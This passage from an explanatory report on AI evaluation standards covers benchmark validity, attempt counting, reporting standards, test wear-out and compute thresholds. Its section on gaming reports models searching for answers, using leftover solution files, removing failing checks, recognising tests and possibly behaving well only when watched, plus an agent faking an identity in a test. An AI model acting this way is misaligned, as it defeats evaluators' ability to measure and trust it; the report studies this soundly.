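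The third exercise also had a hacking strand, in which the UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on two benchmarks, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made little difference, but one model did worse when the testers made its output more random. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Both models did far better on Intercode's 79 tasks than on the 40 harder ones in Cybench. Small differences between laboratories may therefore not matter much for reproducibility. However, a model's apparent hacking ability depended largely on which questions the testers used, which raises doubts about validity.

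How testers count repeated attempts can matter just as much. Each model got ten attempts at each task. On Intercode, one model sometimes solved and sometimes failed 57% of the tasks, and the other did so for 49%. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score is 20%, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 89%.

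Both numbers are correct, so a standard would have to specify which one to use. In the exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so requiring five might have seemed sensible.

Findings like these can go out of date. In the joint exercise, doubling a model's budget for processing text from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) barely improved its results. But the network's guidance links to work by the AI Security Institute showing that larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. If a committee had fixed the lower budget after the exercise, it could have underestimated other models.

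Testers can repeat each other's work only if they know what was done. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. To meet its criteria, a developer explains how a test relates to a real threat, how it built and scored the test, how it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how well people did on the same questions. Outsiders can check a company's published report against the criteria to see what is missing. A complete report can still describe a poor test, but it gives a regulator enough detail to notice the flaws.

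Even the method for calculating a benchmark result's margin of error is unsettled. NIST analysed results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that a newer statistical method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This is a reason for standards to require a margin of error without prescribing how to calculate it.

### Whether developers or models can game the test

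NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that uses hidden data to keep test questions out of models' training data. NIST warned against drawing strong conclusions from the early results because the programme started with few tests, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Hidden test questions are hard for other countries to check, as were the unexplained points in the NSA's random-number generator. As a compromise, institutes in several countries could see the questions while developers could not, but a leak becomes more likely as more people see them.

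Models can also cheat during the test. The network's guidance mentions models that searched for the answers online, found solution files left on the test computer, or removed checks that their work did not pass. In August 2026, METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken the rules on a large scale, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

A harder problem is that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

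In training, an AI model might learn to behave well only when there are signs that it is being watched, as Volkswagen's software did, though without anyone intending it. A model can also behave worse in a test than it would in real use. In the network's third joint test, one agent created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while describing the task as a simulation that people should use responsibly. It might have refused if the application had seemed real, so the test may have made it look more dangerous than it was. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation.

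Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested, and evaluators can report this. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and measuring that is still an open research problem, according to the network's guidance. More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize, but they cost more, and a fully realistic test involving chemical weapons would be dangerous.

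### How quickly tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the most widely used tests of AI programming. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems from real software projects, after paying programmers to remove faulty problems from an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

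SWE-bench Verified was useful for 18 months, the shortest usual development time for an ISO/IEC standard. If a committee had started writing a standard around the test on the day of its release, the standard would have come out, at best, just as the test stopped being useful. The test was public, and a hidden one might last longer. But hiding the questions would not have corrected the faulty checks, and it does not stop models from becoming so capable that they all get nearly full marks.

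Testers also have less time than they used to. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for exam-style tests, but a laboratory trial that requires several weeks of work by volunteers cannot finish in a few days.

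Downloadable models leave even less room for delay. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, just over eight weeks later. If a trial of GLM-5.2 had taken ten weeks to organise and run, starting at its release, the results would have arrived after GLM-5.3 had replaced it. They would still matter to people using GLM-5.2, but they would come too late to prevent its release.

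### Training computation as an early measure

While tests were still immature, governments started to rely on a number that is easier to obtain. Developers can estimate how much computation it took to train a model with a simple formula,

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the numeric values the model learns) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to improve the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations.

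Llama 3.1 405B, the model from the network's first joint test, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for systemic risk, so the stricter European duties would apply to a model of this size. It is well below 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in American law, which President Joe Biden introduced in an October 2023 executive order requiring developers of larger models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by the end of that year California and New York had both used 10<sup>26</sup> in new laws on frontier AI.

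Anyone who knows N and D will get the same answer from the formula, but that answer is a less and less reliable measure of danger. In December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek still reported better results than Llama's on most benchmarks.

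Better training methods explain part of this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be between five and 14. EU negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023. If the eight-month pace has continued for the three years since, a developer could now match a model trained at that threshold with about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 4% of the original amount.

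Developers now also do much of their training after the stage the formula describes. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The EU and California count this computation in principle, but 6ND does not include it, so regulators depend on more detailed figures from the developer. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can also gain much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

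Computation during use is a bigger gap, because a model can solve harder problems without further training if it runs for longer. Two users of the same model could therefore get very different abilities, depending on how much computation they pay for.

The laws provide for updates, but so far none appears to have changed its threshold because of these developments. The AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold as technology improves, and treat a model below it as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it. The Act's general threshold is still 10<sup>25</sup>. California's technology department must review the state law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A threshold is still useful for deciding which developers must run proper tests, as long as nobody assumes a model below it is safe.

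### What governments could standardise now

| Part of an evaluation | Ready for a common standard? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a report | Yes | The institutes agree on most of what it should include |
| Logs, version labels and separate questions for the final score | Yes | They suit almost any automated test and do not depend on the model |
| Use of AI judges | Partly | Evaluators should check them against people, but there is no agreed limit on disagreement |
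| Attempts and computing budget | Only the duty to report them | The right amount changes as models improve |
| Training computation | The counting method, but not a permanent threshold | The same amount now produces much more capable models |
| Questions and tasks | No | They can lose their value in less than two years |
| Tests of agents and uplift | No | The network has no guidance of its own, and NIST's uplift guidance is a draft |
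| Pass marks | No | Test scores do not reliably predict real harm |

A reporting standard would cover the test itself, unlike a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Thirty countries could require every developer to disclose which chemical weapons test it used, how many attempts the model got, who graded the answers and how often the graders disagreed. A developer could still choose an easy test, but regulators in all thirty countries could see that it had.

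They could also learn when the exam was ready for more than that. If institutes gave both the exam and the laboratory trial to the same ten models, they could check whether models with higher exam scores also helped volunteers more. If that held for later models too, governments would have good reason to adopt the exam as a cheap common test. If it did not, they would have avoided writing a misleading test into thirty countries' laws.
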